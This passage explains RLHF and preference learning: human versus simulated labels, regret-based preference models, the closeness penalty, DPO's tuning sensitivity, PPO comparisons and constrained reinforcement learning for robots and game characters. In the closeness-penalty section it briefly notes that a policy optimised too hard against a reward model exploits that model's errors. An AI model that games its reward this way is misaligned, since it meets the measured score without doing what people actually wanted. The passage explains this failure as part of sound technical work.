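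Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared simulated labels with human ones in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run, using ten rounds of 100 comparisons for each task. Fifty people judged every pair, and the majority answer became the label. The table shows performance as a fraction of what agents achieved with the hand-written reward over the same period.

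| Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round, human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After the first round, simulated | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| After the last round, human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round, simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Human labels worked better at first, when the walker was mostly thrashing. People often called such pairs a tie, while the simulated teacher always picked a winner. Simulated labels worked better at the end, when the walker was nearly doing the task and the differences were subtle. Experiments with simulated labels may therefore give a fair estimate of how quickly an agent learns the basics from people, but too optimistic an estimate of its final performance.

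Part of the final gap may reflect different ideas of the task. Agents are scored by their return under the hand-written reward, so an agent that does what people want can still score badly if that differs slightly from what the reward measures. For example, the policy trained to walk from human labels ran instead.

Agreement between the raters poorly predicted how useful their labels were. It rose from almost none to moderate during training, while the human labels fell behind. After the first round, training on the 100 pairs with the most agreement gave worse results than training on 100 random pairs, both for standing (0.55 against 0.66) and for walking (0.56 against 0.87). Pairs that everyone agrees on are probably easy, so the reward model learns less from them.

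The study also shows that a label count can greatly understate the human effort involved. Each agent learned from 1,000 labels, but 2,033 participants made about 138 judgements each, or roughly 280,000 in total. At four seconds per judgement, that is over 300 hours of human time for three tasks. A team that used one rater per pair would need far less time but would probably get noisier labels.

### What does a comparison reveal?

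The Bradley–Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues applied it, assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also care about where a clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a speeding car escaping an imminent crash with only a scrape, and the second shows a car heading for a brick wall that it hasn't hit when the clip ends. The first clip has the lower return because of the scrape, yet most people would presumably prefer it.

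They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, or shortfall from the best possible behaviour. When every action has a predictable result,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the best return available from a state. Suppose an agent is five steps from its goal and each step costs 1, so V(start) = −5. Two steps towards the goal earn −2 and leave it three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps in the wrong direction also earn −2 but leave it seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The return model gives a 50% chance that a person prefers the first clip. Putting minus the regret into the same formula gives 98%.

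The return model has another weakness when runs can end at different times. Adding the same number to the reward for every step changes the returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. In the example, a reward of +1 per step would fit the comparisons as well as −1, but an agent trained on it would avoid the goal forever. Christiano and colleagues didn't face this problem because they had removed early endings from their tasks. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model doesn't have this weakness.

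Both models were tested on 1,812 choices that 50 people made in a small delivery game after being taught its reward. The average loss was 0.57 with regret and 0.62 with return, against 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the option a person chose, and the return model about 54%. The improvement is consistent but small, and both models leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

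The difference mattered more when labels were scarce. With about 180 or more comparisons, both models always led to near-optimal behaviour, but with fewer than 100, the regret model succeeded more often. These results include extra pairs that the researchers collected specifically to help the return model. Without them, it did worse than acting at random.

Using regret requires the algorithm to estimate the best possible return under every reward it considers, which takes more computing and is difficult outside small problems. The model also relies on people recognising good decisions, which a novice watching a surgical robot may not do.

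### Changing the question

A designer can also try to make people's choices fit the formula, rather than look for a formula that fits better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways of doing this in the same delivery game.

In an experiment with 124 participants, displaying each clip's return or regret made people's choices follow the displayed measure more closely. This was a proof of concept, since displaying either measure requires already knowing the reward.

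Teaching people to calculate return or regret also worked, with ten people in each group. When the researchers taught another set of participants using the delivery game and then tested them in a different game, only the return group chose differently from the control group. The regret group reported more trouble concentrating, probably because regret takes more effort to calculate.

The easiest change was to the wording of the question. One group of nine saw "Which path do you prefer?", another saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second question moved choices slightly towards return. The third moved them slightly towards regret, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

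In most conditions, the reward learned from the altered choices led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the reward learned from the control group's choices. The exception was the group trained to judge by return in the original game, whose choices produced a worse reward than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the return model's inability to distinguish rewards that differ by a constant. Getting people to follow a model more closely doesn't help if the model discards information the agent needs.

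The statistical tests compared individual choices, around 50 from each person. Choices by the same person tend to be similar, so with nine or ten people per group the results are less certain than the p-values indicate. Still, a team can try two wordings on a few dozen pairs in an afternoon, which costs much less than doubling the number of labels.

### Language models and the closeness penalty

The dispute between return and regret matters less for most language models. People usually compare two complete responses to one prompt, so nothing follows the text they judge, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the two models of preference largely coincide in this case. The dispute could matter more for agents that work through many steps, where a person might see only part of the job.

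The Bradley–Terry formula works as before, with the reward model's scores for two responses in place of the returns of two clips. The RLHF objective also includes the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so for a single response y to prompt x the quantity to maximise is

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

A response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the starting model therefore loses 2.3β. Averaged over the model's own responses, the logarithm equals D_KL. The policy that maximises the average has a simple form:

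π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the starting model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and the reward model scores B higher by 2. With a penalty weight of β = 10, the trained model gives B 12% of the time. This rises to 45% with β = 1 and 86% with β = 0.5. Without a penalty, the model would always give B. Direct preference optimisation uses the same formula to train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

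The penalty is useful because the reward model was trained mostly on responses like the starting model's. Its scores become less reliable as responses differ more from these, and a policy optimized too far against the scores ends up exploiting the reward model's errors. In the Atari experiments, people corrected such errors by labelling the agent's latest behaviour. A penalty partly replaces those new labels by keeping the policy close to the responses that the old labels cover. It also limits how much the policy can improve, and it rules out any response that the starting model would never write.

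*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) made the approach famous with InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked four to nine model responses to each prompt. The reward model's training set contained roughly 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, although the pairs from one ranking aren't independent. People preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But GPT-3 hadn't been trained to follow instructions, while InstructGPT had learned from both the contractors' examples and their rankings, so the result doesn't show how much the rankings contributed.

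An earlier study of text summaries, *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), measured more directly how much extra labels help. It trained reward models on up to about 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data made the reward model about 1.1 percentage points better at predicting people's choices, while each doubling of the model's size added about 1.8 points. At 1.1 points per doubling, going from 8,000 labels to 64,000 adds about 3.3 points, and gaining another 3.3 would require 512,000 labels. Other tasks will have different rates, and better predictions don't guarantee a better policy, but the steep rise in the number of labels needed for each further gain helps explain why developers often have language models make many of the comparisons.

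Careful labeling can make up for having fewer labels. *HelpSteer2* (Wang et al., 2024) used only about 10,000 pairs of responses, roughly a tenth of the size of earlier public datasets, and reported the best score at the time on a standard test of reward models. Its reward models were also built on strong language models, so the quality of the labels doesn't fully explain the result. A reward model built on a better language model needs to learn less from people, so label counts from 2020 or 2022 probably overstate what a similar task would need today.

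## Ease of tuning: training directly on preferences

Collecting comparisons is only part of the work in RLHF, because the reward model and the reinforcement learning that follows both have settings that can spoil the result. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons in a single supervised stage, and its advocates claim that this makes it much easier to tune. The claim combines four things that researchers can measure separately:

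- the number of settings that somebody has to choose
- sensitivity, or how much worse the result gets when a setting is wrong
- transfer, or whether settings that work for one model and dataset also work for another
- the cost of finding good settings, in computing time and engineers' time

A method can be easy to tune by one measure and hard to tune by another. For example, a method with two settings that must both be exactly right could be harder to tune than one with twenty settings that hardly matter.

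### From the RLHF objective to a single loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective. Written out in full, it is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1. RLHF starts with a reward and searches for the policy. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in reverse, to find the reward under which a given policy is the best one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

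r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the difference is

m = β [log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))]

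and the predicted chance that a person prefers y_w is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The loss is the same as for a reward model, −log of this probability. In DPO, however, adjusting the predictions means adjusting the policy itself, so there is no second stage.

Take the starting model from the earlier RLHF example, which gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and suppose that people prefer B. Before training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so m = 0, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Now suppose training raises B to 45% and lowers A to 55%. With β = 1,

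m = log(0.45 / 0.10) − log(0.55 / 0.90) = 1.50 + 0.49 ≈ 2

The predicted chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. With the same β, RLHF reached this policy too.

β determines how far the policy has to move to fit the comparisons. With β = 0.1, the same change in the policy gives m = 0.2, a predicted chance of 55% and a loss of 0.60, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart. To reach m = 2, it would have to multiply the odds of B against A by e²⁰, or about 485 million, instead of by 7.4. As in RLHF, a small β therefore permits large departures from the starting model. The learning rate also affects how far the policy moves, which is a good reason to tune the two together.

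Pairs that the policy currently gets wrong have the most influence on each update. A pair's weight is 1 minus the predicted chance of the person's choice, so it is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.88 at m = −2. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

### The original claim

Rafailov and colleagues described DPO as stable and computationally lightweight, and reported good results with "virtually no tuning of hyperparameters". *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats that DPO is much simpler to implement and more stable to train. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes DPO as more efficient in computing, speed and engineering effort than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF.

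DPO has fewer settings to tune than RLHF. A developer still has to choose β, the learning rate, the batch size (how many examples go into each update) and the length of training. RLHF needs similar choices for the reward model and again for the policy, plus others specific to reinforcement learning, such as how many responses to generate. The reward model may be easier to tune than the policy. *ResponseRank* (2025) varied six settings of reward-model training and found reasonable performance across a range of values, with the learning rate and the length of training mattering most.

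The original evidence on sensitivity was much more limited. In the most controlled experiment, models continued film reviews in a positive tone, and an automatic classifier supplied the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues did 22 training runs across several methods, including four values of β for DPO and four limits on PPO's distance from the starting model. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance, even when PPO could train on the true reward. This is good evidence that DPO optimises the shared objective well, but the runs didn't vary the learning rate, so they don't show how much a bad one would hurt performance.

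On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, even though the researchers had barely tuned DPO's β. DPO was also less sensitive to the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are. The dialogue experiment was less informative, because its only PPO model was a public one that did no better than its base model. None of the models tested had more than 6 billion parameters.

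### How much the settings matter

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested sensitivity far more thoroughly. They used Qwen3, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. After fine-tuning each model on example responses, they ran DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs with 10 to 18 combinations of learning rate and β. They scored the results on eleven benchmarks. A language model judged chat responses in four of these, and the other seven used automatic scoring on subjects such as mathematics and common sense.

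For the 4B model, the best of 16 combinations scored about 295 points above the worst on Elo, the chess rating scale, so it would win 84.5% of comparisons between the two. DPO improved on the starting model by 176 points, which is a 73.3% win rate. The worst combinations scored below the starting model, by about 119 points if the 176-point gain is for the best combination.

None of these combinations was absurd, since the learning rate and β each varied by a factor of only eight. Each combination had only one training run, so luck explains some of the spread. But for luck alone to typically produce a gap of 295 points between the best and worst of 16 runs, scores from repeated runs with the same settings would need a standard deviation of about 84 points, which seems unlikely.

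The best settings also depended on the goal. The 4B model scored best on the chat benchmarks with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, and best on the automatically scored ones with a rate five times as high, 2 × 10⁻⁶.

Developers usually tune a supervised method by checking its loss on examples they kept out of training. This takes little compute, but it worked poorly for DPO. Mahadik and colleagues scored each combination of settings by its regret, which was 0 for the best combination they tested and 1 for the worst. Choosing the combination with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.53 across all benchmarks, about what a random choice would give if the scores were evenly spread. On the smallest model, the combination with the lowest loss was the worst one for chat.

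The loss doesn't reliably predict performance, partly because it includes β, so losses at different values of β aren't comparable. Even among runs with the same β, the correlation between loss and performance changed sign from one model size to another. A developer therefore has to generate responses and score them, which removes some of the convenience of a supervised method.

### Do good settings carry over?

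Developers could avoid most of this work if they could copy settings from a published recipe or find them on a small model. Mahadik and colleagues tested this by ranking nine combinations at every model size and measuring how well the rankings agreed, using a rank correlation similar to Kendall's tau.

For chat performance, the correlation was 0.70 between the 0.6B and 1.7B models, and between 0.48 and 0.82 among the three larger ones. It was negative for every pairing of a small model with a large one, from −0.13 to −0.72, so settings that suited a small model tended to be bad for a large one. A smaller gap in parameter count didn't reliably make settings transfer better either. When the researchers used all eleven benchmarks, copying the best combination from the 1.7B model to the 4B model gave the worst result of the nine.

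The smallest model may be an especially poor choice for tuning. Rankings from two language-model judges had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 for the larger models but −0.27 for the 0.6B model, whose responses may have been too similar to rank.

Settings didn't transfer reliably between datasets either. The researchers reran the nine combinations on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs, and measured the regret from using the settings that worked best on the original data.

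| Model size | Regret from reusing the settings on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 0.25 |
| 4B | 0.67 |
| 8B | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1.00 |

The amount of data may partly explain this. Training on UltraFeedback took 469 updates instead of 2,031, and a shorter run may need a higher learning rate to move the policy as far. Either way, a developer who changes the dataset has to tune again.

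### The cost of finding good settings

Full searches take a lot of computing time. For the 14B model, Mahadik and colleagues tried 17 combinations, which took 2,809 GPU hours of training, or about 165 each, and another 614 GPU hours of evaluation. Across all the experiments, evaluation accounted for 29% of the computing time.

Partial runs can reduce this cost. After 600 updates, about 30% of training, the ranking of the combinations already resembled the final one, with correlations of 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63 from the smallest model to the largest. For the 4B model, choosing the leader at that point gave the best final result. For the 14B model, where the early ranking was less reliable, a developer might train all 17 combinations to 30% and finish only the best four. This would take the equivalent of

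17 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.7 = 7.9

full runs, or about 1,300 GPU hours of training instead of 2,809.

Search algorithms that use earlier results to choose the next settings can also help. The researchers compared four of them with random search, using models fitted to the recorded results instead of new training runs. Several did better than random search when the budget allowed many trials, but none did detectably better on a budget of about two full runs, which generally ran out before the algorithms had learned enough to choose well.

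DPO is therefore easy to set up but not always easy to tune. The original experiments did use "virtually no tuning", but a team that tunes as little on a new model could get no benefit from the method.

### Variants that promise less tuning

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to the DPO loss, some to make β easier to choose. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results that show why β is hard to choose. When the two responses in each pair were close in quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the win rate from 43% to 33%. When one response was much better, the same change raised the win rate from 7% to 31%. The right β therefore depends on the quality gap between the paired responses, which developers rarely measure.

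SimPO, a popular variant, saves memory because it doesn't need the starting model during training. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token and requires the preferred response to lead by a margin γ, which is an extra setting to tune. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, reducing γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3% to 49% on pairs of responses similar in quality, but made little difference on pairs with a clear winner.

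Some variants, such as β-DPO and ε-DPO, adjust β automatically, but β-DPO also filters out unusual pairs, and that filter has its own setting. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) concludes that, of the methods it reviews, only SimPER removes these settings from the objective entirely rather than just reducing the tuning burden. Fan and colleagues consider SimPER's performance unsatisfactory. Their own method has one setting, ξ, which developers choose by measuring the gaps between preferred and rejected responses before training and taking a high percentile. They report strong results across a reasonable range of ξ, but they ran these tests themselves, and developers still have to choose a learning rate.

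*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) provides a more independent comparison. Li trained a 1.5B model with ordinary DPO and 19 variants, five times each, and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than ordinary DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points.

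The variants may still differ. ORPO, which combines preference learning with supervised fine-tuning, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but the difference (p = 0.013) missed the strict threshold of 0.0026. Five runs per method were too few to detect modest gains reliably. Li also fixed the settings in advance, with a stated β of 0.1, instead of tuning each method. If SimPO also used that value, which is far below the 2 and 10 that Fan and colleagues used for it, its poor score may reflect its settings.

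In a separate comparison across model sizes, the ranking of the methods changed dramatically:

| GSM8K accuracy | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared error around a target margin, and KTO learns from single responses that people label good or bad. A form of online reinforcement learning did best at 1.5B, with 58.0%, but Li didn't report a 7B result for it.

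Much of the reversal seems to come from formatting, because the benchmark gave credit only for answers in the required format. With a more lenient check, SimPO's score at 7B would be 4.9 points lower and that of supervised fine-tuning 3.9 points higher, shrinking the gap between them from 9.4 points to about 0.6. The 7B models were also trained by updating only a small set of added weights, although this made little difference in a test at 3B. The best settings for DPO change with model size, so fixed settings may also have suited different methods at different sizes.

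A developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from tuning the learning rate and β of ordinary DPO than from trying several variants at their default settings.

### Does the simpler method give up quality?

Ease of tuning is worth less if the finished model is worse. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO and PPO on dialogue and programming, and PPO did better in every experiment. The difference in dialogue was moderate. GPT-4 rated PPO's responses better in 42% of cases, DPO's better in 30%, and the rest as ties.

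The difference was much larger on competitive programming problems. PPO raised a 34B model's solve rate from 15.2% to 22.4%, while DPO reduced it to zero and left the model writing meaningless code. PPO's reward came directly from unit tests instead of a reward model, so the result is stronger evidence for reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward than for RLHF. The DPO experiments mainly varied the starting model and the data, and a different learning rate might have prevented the collapse.

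PPO needed careful tuning too. On another set of programming problems, the 34B starting model solved 38.6% of the introductory ones. Xu and colleagues then added three techniques to a basic version of PPO, one after another:

| Version of PPO | Introductory problems solved |
|---|---|
| Basic, with a batch size of 64 | 18.0% |
| With normalised advantages | 38.1% |
| With a larger batch as well | 42.3% |
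| With a gradually updated reference model as well | 44.4% |

An advantage measures how much better an action was than expected, and normalising advantages puts them on a common scale. A developer who tried only the basic version of PPO would have concluded that it was harmful.

DPO replaced some of the work of tuning settings with work on preparing data. In a safety experiment, a model trained on unrelated instructions and then with DPO gave safe responses 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model on the safe responses in the preference dataset before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe, or both unsafe, raised it to 95.8%, but removing the pairs of safe responses also made the model much less helpful. PPO reached 99.5% from the original starting model without any of this preparation.

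Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for DPO's dependence on data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the starting model never writes the third, and the only comparison prefers the first to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has zero probability, so a policy that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% has the same loss as one that always writes the first. PPO applies the closeness penalty to responses the policy generates during training, so the policy can't end up writing a response that the starting model never writes.

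### Why two stages can beat one

It is surprising that a separate reward model helps, because it learns from the same comparisons as DPO, and generating more responses adds no information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two approaches have the same solution if training is perfect and the reward model can represent the same rewards as the policy.

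They then compared the approaches on summaries of Reddit posts, using the same starting model, comparisons and training settings. To rule out differences between DPO and PPO as algorithms, they used DPO in both cases:

1. The one-stage version trained the policy directly on the human comparisons.
2. The two-stage version first trained a reward model on those comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst.

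The two-stage version won consistently, with GPT-4o as the judge and three seeds per experiment. Its lead in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers varied the number of comparisons. The baseline was strong because they had spent a lot of time tuning one-stage DPO and reached much higher scores than earlier papers.

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for why a second stage helps. Generating summaries for almost three times as many posts barely helped, so the benefit probably doesn't come simply from extra training examples. A second stage still helped when all the comparisons came from a narrow range of summaries, which counts against the idea that reward models are just better at using varied data.

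They favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing a good one. A reward model only has to learn to judge summaries, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy whose summaries score highly. DPO has to learn to write summaries directly from the comparisons. The same reasoning supports inverse reinforcement learning over behavioural cloning when the reward is simpler than the policy. Two observations fit this explanation. Separate reward models predicted held-out choices better than the rewards implied by DPO policies, and a reward model much smaller than the policy ranked summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

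If the explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this with summaries only two words long, and a second stage improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. They also tested a reward that measured word overlap with a particular human-written summary, so that judging required knowing that summary, and the second stage didn't help at all. These results support the prediction, but both tests also changed the task and the source of the labels, so other explanations remain possible.

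The most useful finding for tuning may be that a second stage doesn't require PPO, so developers can train a reward model and keep DPO's simpler training procedure. They must still generate and rank the responses, and the reward model has its own settings. Swamy and colleagues used the same DPO settings in both versions, but the results on transfer between datasets suggest that other developers can't count on being able to do the same.

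### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures how much more tuning RLHF needs than DPO. Xu and colleagues show that PPO can be very sensitive to its settings, but they don't compare the resources needed to find good ones for each method. Mahadik and colleagues measured those resources in detail, but only for DPO. A direct test would give both methods the same number of GPU hours, including failed runs and evaluation, record the engineers' time, and compare the best models each method produced. No published study appears to have done this.

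Whether DPO or RLHF scores higher could depend on the compute budget for tuning. In an invented example, a DPO run takes 100 GPU hours and an RLHF run takes 400. Scores from randomly chosen settings average 50 for DPO and 53 for RLHF, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. With 2,000 GPU hours, a team could try 20 DPO settings and expect the best to score about 59.3, or try five RLHF settings and expect about 58.8. With 8,000 GPU hours, it could try 80 DPO settings and expect about 62.1, or 20 RLHF settings and expect about 62.3.

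## Ease of tuning: constraints in place of reward weights

Designers of robots and game characters usually write rewards that add up several terms, and they have to choose a weight for each. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) write in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that rewards for legged robots often have ten or more terms and often take several months to tune. Constrained reinforcement learning replaces some of the weights with limits. Its advocates claim that limits are easier to choose because they have units, such as hours or metres per second.

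### Guessing exchange rates

The thermostat's owner wanted as much comfort as possible from six hours of heating a day. A penalty for heating can't express this directly, because the heating time that results from a guessed trade-off between comfort and heating depends on the insulation, the weather and the training algorithm.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argue in *Position* (2025) that a penalty weight sets a trade-off rather than a level, so reaching a particular level usually takes repeated training runs. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. Searching for a suitable penalty weight took seven training runs, while a constrained method can reach the target in one.

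Small changes in a weight can also have large effects. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent tuned the reward for a simulated four-legged robot over successive waves of experiments. Strengthening the stability penalties up to a weight of −10 helped the robot follow speed commands, but a weight of −12 was destructive. Higher weights on following the commands increased the total reward but made the robot follow them less accurately.

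Sometimes no weight works. Imagine a stone house that takes hours to warm up:

| Heating per day | Comfort per day |
|---|---|
| 0 hours | 0 hours |
| 6 hours | 6 hours |
| 12 hours | 16 hours |

If each hour of comfort adds 1 to the return and each hour of heating subtracts w, the returns for zero, six and twelve hours of heating are 0, 6 − 6w and 16 − 12w. Six hours beats none only if w is below 1, and beats twelve only if w is above 1.67. No weight meets both conditions, so the agent will heat for twelve hours or not at all.

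### A penalty that adjusts itself

A constrained problem keeps the limits separate from the reward:

maximise J_R(π), subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for every limit k

J_R is the policy's expected return, J_k is its expected total or average of some cost, such as hours of heating, and d_k is the limit on that cost. The most common way to solve the problem is to combine everything into one quantity, the Lagrangian:

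L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ λ_k (J_k(π) − d_k)

Each λ_k is a number of zero or more called a Lagrange multiplier. Training adjusts the policy to increase L and the multipliers to decrease it. For the policy, this is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward minus λ_k times each cost. The multipliers follow a simple rule:

λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η (J_k(π) − d_k))

where η is the step size. When the policy exceeds a limit, the penalty for that cost rises. When there is slack, the penalty falls, and it can fall to zero.

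For example, suppose an agent in a better-insulated house heats for 8 − 2λ hours a day once it has adapted to a penalty of λ. The limit is six hours and the step size is 0.25.

| Update | Multiplier | Heating | Over the limit | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 hours | 2 hours | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 7 hours | 1 hour | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 6.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 6.25 hours | 0.25 hours | 0.9375 |

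The multiplier approaches 1, the value at which the agent heats for exactly six hours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for breaking the limit. If the owner lowered the limit to five hours, the same rule would bring the multiplier to 1.5. In practice, the algorithm updates the policy and the multipliers together instead of waiting for the agent to adapt fully.

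### Searching for weights in a video game

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) compares constraints with reward weights in work at the game company Ubisoft, where designers want computer-controlled characters to behave in particular ways. In a small arena, a character had to reach a goal while meeting up to three requirements: looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time, and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time.

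They first tried penalties. For each requirement they tested seven weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for 3 million steps with each combination of weights.

| Requirements | Combinations tried | Combinations that met them and reached the goal reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

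Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking to the goal, so all seven weights satisfied the requirement to look at it. Lava often lies in the way, so the agent walked through it when the lava penalty was too low and neglected the goal when the penalty was too high. The search with three requirements used about a billion environment steps and found no weights that satisfied all three.

An engineer would probably search more cleverly, for instance by starting from one of the two combinations that worked and adding a small energy penalty. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expertise or other search strategies can reduce the work. But a grid with seven values per weight is already coarse, and each extra requirement makes it seven times larger.

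For the constrained method, Roy and colleagues defined each cost as 1 when the character does something unwanted and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of time the character spends doing it, so a designer who wants the character in lava at most 1% of the time sets the limit to 0.01. Limits on other kinds of cost can be hard to guess. Roy and colleagues describe an earlier project in which researchers had to first train an unconstrained agent to see what values were typical.

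The method worked for each of five requirements separately (the other two were limits on speed and on time spent off the ground). With all five together, agents met the requirements but never learned to reach the goal. Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding a sixth requirement, that the agent reach the goal in 99% of runs. Learning was much faster when they also used that requirement's multiplier to increase the weight of the main reward, which gives credit for progress towards the goal. On average over five seeds, the resulting agents met all five original requirements and reached the goal.

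Each of these agents trained for 10 million steps, about a hundredth of the total steps in the largest grid search. However, this was more than three times as long as any single agent in the grid search trained, so some of the 343 combinations might have worked with more training. The paper also doesn't count the runs needed to develop the method, including the ones that revealed the problem with five limits.

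The method also worked on a much larger map with buildings, mountains and four requirements, where training took up to 50 million steps, but some settings had to change. The required success rate was 80% instead of 99%, and the multipliers' learning rate was 600 times smaller, though they updated at every step instead of every 2,000 steps.

### Limits for legged robots

Kim and colleagues trained walking controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, weighing between 11 and 135 kg. Their reward had only three terms, for following speed commands, using little torque and moving smoothly. They specified the other requirements as eleven limits, including limits on joint angles, foot slippage and the timing of steps. They took some limits directly from the files that describe each robot's hardware.

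Moving from one robot to another required changing only one reward weight, for torque. Some limits also changed, but for reasons an engineer could anticipate. For example, a small robot can't lift its feet as high as a large one.

As a baseline, they carefully tuned a twelve-term reward for one robot, Raibo. The resulting controller tracked speed more accurately than the constrained one, with an error of 0.36 against 0.50, although changing the formula for the constrained method's speed reward almost closed the gap. They then moved both methods to Anymal C, which is twice as heavy, without retuning the weights. The constrained controller still walked well, while the one trained on the twelve-term reward followed commands poorly and held the robot's legs in odd positions.

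Kim and colleagues also compared tuning with penalties and tuning with limits, using a simulated robot that bumped its body on the ground, slipped and used the wrong gait. Fixing these problems took nine training runs with penalties, partly because a penalty strong enough to stop the slipping also slowed the robot down. With limits, it took three runs, one for each problem. Their full-scale controllers needed about 24 hours for the main stage of training, so saving six runs could save most of a week. However, this was a single example by researchers who favoured limits, and they changed the penalties by factors of 10 or 100.

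The most detailed recent comparison, *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026), tested smoothness rewards against limits on joint speed, acceleration, torque and the rate at which commands change in a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. Its method, DeCap, sets much tighter limits for the arms than for the legs, which have to react to the ground. In simulation, with three seeds, the rate of change in the arms was 1.72 with smoothness rewards and 0.65 with DeCap. One fixed set of limits also worked on a real robot across five kinds of terrain.

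Limits alone don't explain the improvement, because three existing constraint-based methods scored between 1.57 and 1.76, about the same as the smoothness rewards. DeCap penalises the robot as it approaches a limit, but it still scored 0.83 without that penalty. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the tight, separate limits for the arms. Separate reward weights for arms and legs might achieve some of the same gain.

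In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a limit on the energy use of a child-sized humanoid and report that it used about 2.3 times less energy than with a weighted reward. They still had to find the limit by adjusting it step by step, but they could make each adjustment in units of energy. The size of the saving also depends on how thoroughly they tuned the weighted reward.

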